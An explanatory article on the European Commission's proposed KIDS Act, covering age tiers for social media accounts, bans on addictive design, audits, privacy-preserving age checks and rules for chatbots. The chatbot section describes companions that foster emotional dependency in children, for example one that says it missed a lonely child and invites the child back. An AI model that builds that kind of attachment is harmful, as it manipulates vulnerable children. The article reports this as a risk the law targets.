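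The panel recommended no screens for the youngest children, supervised use from 3 to 12, growing independence from 13 and autonomous use from 16. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, reports that the panel also called for EU-wide restrictions on social media for under-13s in its 156-page document. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, one of the panel's six principles was that rules should suit a child's stage of development.

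The research supports some of these age bands better than others. The advice for the youngest children resembles that of the World Health Organization, which since 2019 has recommended no screen time for one-year-olds and at most an hour a day for two-year-olds. The WHO rated the evidence behind that recommendation as very low quality. There is little research on social media use between ages 3 and 12, so the case for having an adult nearby depends mostly on what children can't yet judge.

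The band that starts at 13 is harder to defend. In the Melbourne study, heavy use at 12 and 13 had the strongest link to later depressive symptoms, so the panel would start to loosen control at an age that looks risky. The British study gives some support for 16, since the link disappeared for boys at that age, but the figures for girls give none.

### Mini accounts at 13, full accounts at 15

The Commission adopted its proposal on 17 September 2026. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes three tiers for social media and video-sharing services. Children under 13 could not have their own account, but a parent could let them use some video services designed for young children through an account the parent controls. At 13 and 14, children could have a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with restricted features, contacts and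 screen time. From 15, they could open an account without anyone's permission.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, puts the time limit at one hour a day, both for mini accounts and for younger children's video accounts. The limit would end at 15, so headlines about a cap on teenagers' use are too broad. If the hour applies to each mini account separately, a 13-year-old with accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat could spend three hours a day on them. If it covers all mini accounts together, the companies or the phone would have to keep a shared count.

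Other rules would protect everyone under 18. Article 9 would ban social media and video services from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire's examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly. Stanciuc adds that strangers could not message minors, feeds could not rely on tracking, and profiles would be private by default, with location, camera and microphone switched off.

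Companies would have to apply these protections unless they had established that a user was over 18. This makes a failed age check less dangerous. In Australia, a 14-year-old who passes as 16 gets the ordinary service. Under the European plan, the same child would get an account too early, but without an endless feed or messages from strangers. The drawback is that adults who don't want to prove their age would also get the version for minors.

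### Making companies prove that a service is safe

The panel wanted companies to show that their services were safe before children could use them, and von der Leyen calls the KIDS Act a reversal of the burden of proof. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must already take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors, but the Commission has to investigate and show that a large platform has not. It opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and took about two years to reach a preliminary finding that the app's design was addictive, while children continued to use the app.

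LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that companies would have to send the Commission a plan for complying with the law, and that an independent auditor would examine each new product or service. The Commission could then order changes based on the auditor's report. If it suspected a violation, it would have to finish its investigation within 90 days. The maximum fine would be 6% of a company's global annual revenue. The Digital Services Act has the same maximum, so the new threat to companies would come mainly from the audits and the deadline.

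Proving that a service lacks a feature is much easier than proving that it causes no harm. An auditor can open a test account and see whether videos play automatically. But severe harms are rare, so a trial has to be very large to rule them out. If a company tests a feature on 1,000 children and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. (With no cases among *n* children, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) Among ten million child users, that rate would mean 30,000 seriously harmed. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test about 30,000 children and find no cases.

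A trial before launch also can't reproduce what happens when a whole school joins, so the comparison Lies Craeynest of Kids Unplugged has made with medicines and toys is only partly apt. In practice, a company would probably have to prove that it had followed a list of design rules. That would still be better than waiting two years for a regulator to act, particularly on features with well-known dangers, such as messages from strangers.

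### Chatbots with no minimum age

Reports about chatbots in the KIDS Act contradict one another. TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* described a draft from before the official presentation that set limits for under-15s. Stanciuc reported that the proposal would switch off AI companions for minors by default. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* ("The EU KIDS Act targets AI chatbots that are too friendly").

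The published text is less strict than any of these suggests. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Article 14 covers both companion and general chatbots and does not bar minors from either. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A chatbot could therefore be friendly and comfort a sad child, as long as its design was unlikely to make the child dependent on it.

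The rule about switching off applies to chatbots inside other products. A social network, video platform or game could not activate a chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. A child would have to look for Snapchat's chatbot to use it, for example. The rule would not switch off ChatGPT for a 13-year-old who went to it directly.

Article 14 would also stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, unless safety required it. This addresses one cause of attachment directly, but Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday, a chatbot that can't use that conversation on Tuesday may misread a vague remark. The safety exception is meant for such cases, but the provider can only recognise them if it has kept the earlier conversation. A smaller drawback is that a pupil who uses a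 chatbot for homework and always confuses numerators and denominators would have to explain the problem each time.

The main difficulty is predicting dependence. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely, tells the child that it missed them and invites them to come back. No single message looks harmful, and the effect may appear only after months. With little research to guide them, providers would have to assess this risk before launch and, unless they were very small, keep monitoring it afterwards.

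The Commission also did not apply its staged approach to chatbots. The same duties would protect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, although, as Roeingh notes, the same design may affect them differently. In December, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the decision to put companions and general chatbots under one set of rules in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026). It also wanted clearer definitions and independent checks that companies were complying.

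### How a 13-year-old would sign up

Suppose Noor, a 13-year-old in Belgium, wants to join TikTok. At present she can enter her date of birth and open an account herself, because Belgium lets children consent to the use of their data at 13. Under the proposal, her father would have to set up a mini account for her through his own (Nicolas, 2026, *EU KIDS Act*). If he isn't on TikTok, he would apparently have to join first.

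TikTok would then need evidence that Noor was at least 13 and that her father was an adult. The proposal lets companies estimate age in some cases and requires them to verify it in others. One accepted method would be the EU's own age verification app, which LaCasse reports was due by the end of 2026. The app is meant to confirm a person's age without telling the service who they are. The most private way to do this is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

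A game with two balls shows how this is possible. Noor has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Sam thinks they look identical. Sam holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Noor tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she is right every time. If they were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Sam is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

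For an age check, a trusted body such as a government office first confirms Noor's date of birth and puts a certificate on her phone, with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. When TikTok asks whether she is at least 13, the phone sends a single mathematical proof that passes TikTok's check only if the phone holds a validly signed certificate with an early enough date of birth. TikTok does not receive the date, the name or the signature.

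A zero-knowledge proof keeps the signature secret so that TikTok and the government office can't use it to identify Noor. A simple certificate that said "over 13" would also hide her name, but its signature would be unique, so the two could compare their records and work out that the certificate was hers.

The proof shows only that the certificate on the phone belongs to someone old enough. Noor's 17-year-old cousin could use his phone to open full accounts for her and her classmates. This would be hard to notice in a fully anonymous system, because nobody could tell that the proofs all came from the same person.

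An age proof also can't show that the man setting up the account is Noor's father. Either someone must keep a record linking the two, or the company must take his word for it, which was Judge Ritz's objection to Ohio's consent law. The stages therefore create a privacy problem that a simple age limit doesn't have.

Once the account was set up, Noor could use it within its limits on contacts and time. At 15, she would show that she was old enough and open her own account. That would be easier in Belgium, where children get an electronic identity card at 12, than in Germany, which doesn't require one until 16.

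### The case for 16, and the case against age checks

The Belgian and Spanish parents' movements want to keep under-16s off platforms until independent experts find the platforms safe. Under the Commission's plan, parents who agree could refuse a mini account at 13 and 14, but would have no legal say once their child turned 15. Until then, they would also face the familiar pressure from other families. The Commission can reply that it has accepted the movements' central demand, that companies should prove their products are safe, and that a safer product makes the exact age less important, but the strength of this reply depends on the quality of the audits.

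The European Parliament also called for a minimum age of 16, in a November 2025 resolution that does not bind the Commission. The resolution and the proposal are closer than they appear from the age limits alone, because 13- to 15-year-olds could still join with a parent's consent, according to the Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The table compares the resolution with the proposal and with the panel's bands, which cover digital services more generally.

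| Age | Expert panel | Commission's proposal | Parliament's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–12 | Supervised use | No account, but some children's video through a parent | No access to social media |
| 13–14 | Growing independence | Mini account through a parent | Access if a parent consents |
| 15 | Growing independence | Own account | Access if a parent consents |
| 16–17 | Autonomous use | Own account | Own account |

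The Commission and Parliament disagree about who should decide whether 15-year-olds use social media. With a parent's permission, the Commission would give a 13-year-old a restricted account, whereas Parliament's resolution set no such limits on accounts opened with consent. Parliament was stricter about chatbots, because it wanted the age of 16 to apply to AI companions too. According to the European Parliament's summary, it also asked the Commission to consider making senior managers personally liable for serious and persistent violations.

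Others object to age limits altogether. Euronews reports that members of Spain's Vox party and some Italian lawmakers consider national bans excessive intervention and prefer education and parental controls. In *How can the EU protect children online while dismantling the very rules*, published before the proposal came out, the digital rights network EDRi argues that children's rights depend on how governments regulate digital systems. It accuses the EU of turning to restrictive technology while weakening its existing safeguards in the name of simplification.

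The KIDS Act partly answers this criticism, since many of its rules are about design and would make voluntary guidelines from 2025 legally binding. But it would still require large-scale age checks. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European Consumer Organisation, told The New York Times that age verification was not a "silver bullet" and would raise serious privacy concerns. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, warned that data linking children to their parents would attract cybercriminals. The group has an interest in lighter rules, but its point is sound, because zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for these links.

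Von der Leyen told a UN meeting that 92% of Europeans want more done to protect children online, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen unveils new EU law on child online safety* (2026). That figure supports action in general, but it doesn't help policymakers choose between the ages of 13, 15 and 16.

### National limits and the French ruling

On its page about the *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the European Commission presents a single age as a way to replace diverging national rules and give all children in the EU similar protection. The conflict over who may set the age predates the proposal. In 2023 France passed a law requiring children under 15 to have a parent's consent for social media accounts, but it never took effect because the Commission considered it incompatible with EU law. France has limited power to impose its own duties on large platforms because an online service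 generally answers to the country where it is based, and most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. The largest platforms also answer to the Commission, which limits France's power further.

France tried again with a ban for under-15s, but this time its own Constitutional Council struck it down, on 14 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Council found that the ban restricted freedom of expression in a way that was not appropriate, necessary or proportionate, and that the legislature had not provided the privacy safeguards that age checks would require.

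The ruling doesn't bind the EU, but opponents could make similar arguments against the KIDS Act in the EU's own courts. The Commission would have better answers than the French government had. A 14-year-old could still use social media through a parent, which makes the restriction milder than a ban, and companies would have to use age checks that protect privacy. The complete ban on under-13s having their own accounts would be harder to defend as mild, although most platforms' terms already exclude them.

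A single European age would also prevent governments from setting stricter rules. Greece plans to bar under-15s from January 2027. If the KIDS Act passed unchanged, Greek parents could presumably give a 13-year-old a mini account that their government had decided to forbid. A country that wanted a minimum age of 16 would apparently have to accept 15.

The proposal is not yet law and needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. On 4 November, Euronews published a lawyer's warning in *The EU KIDS Act* (2026) that companies whose services are not aimed at children could face new obligations too. The Future of Life Institute was still suggesting amendments on 7 December. The Digital Services Act took 22 months to get from proposal to adoption. At that speed, the KIDS Act would pass in the summer of 2028, and a child who was 13 in December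 2026 would be almost old enough for a full account before the first rules applied.

### Whether stages fit the evidence better

A time limit fits the studies of social media better than a ban, because most of them compare heavy use with light use. Heavy users in the Melbourne study who obeyed a one-hour limit would move into its light-use group. In the Adelaide study, 12- to 15-year-old boys who used social media moderately did better than those who used none, which also fits limited access better than a ban.

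At 12 and 13, about 11 more girls per 100 had high depressive symptoms among Melbourne's heavy social media users than among its light users. If 30% of 13-year-old girls are heavy users, social media causes the whole difference and the limit works perfectly, about 3 fewer girls per 100 would have high symptoms a year later. The real benefit would be smaller, since confounding probably explains part of the difference and some girls would evade the limit. The Bradford trial of a one-hour limit should give a better estimate long before the EU is likely to adopt the law.

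The stages fit less well at 15. The time limit, the restrictions on contacts and the parent's control would all end on that birthday. In the British study, 15 was the age at which more social media use was followed by the largest drop in boys' life satisfaction. The design rules would still protect a 15-year-old, but nothing in the three tiers would stop him from spending five hours a day on a service without infinite scroll. A more gradual plan might, for example, remove the limit on contacts at 14 and raise the time limit each year. It would be more complicated, and no researcher has compared children who got access in stages with children who got it all at once.

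Even the Commission's simpler version would be harder to run than Australia's rule. Galissaire warns that a companion chatbot inside a social network could fall under the KIDS Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and consumer law. Regulators would supervise the network under one system and the chatbot under another.

Families would have more to do as well. Von der Leyen promised to put parents "back in the driving seat", which for social media accounts would really mean only the two years when the child is 13 and 14. A parent would then have to set up a mini account for each service the child wanted, and perhaps an account of their own. The automatic time limit would help, because it doesn't depend on a parent noticing how long the child has been online. Choosing suitable contacts and talking about what happens on the account would still take time and some knowledge of the app.

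Parents who read the local language poorly or distrust identity apps may never complete the process. For their children, and for children whose parents refuse, the European plan would in effect set a minimum age of 15. Classmates with more confident parents would have two years of guided practice by then.
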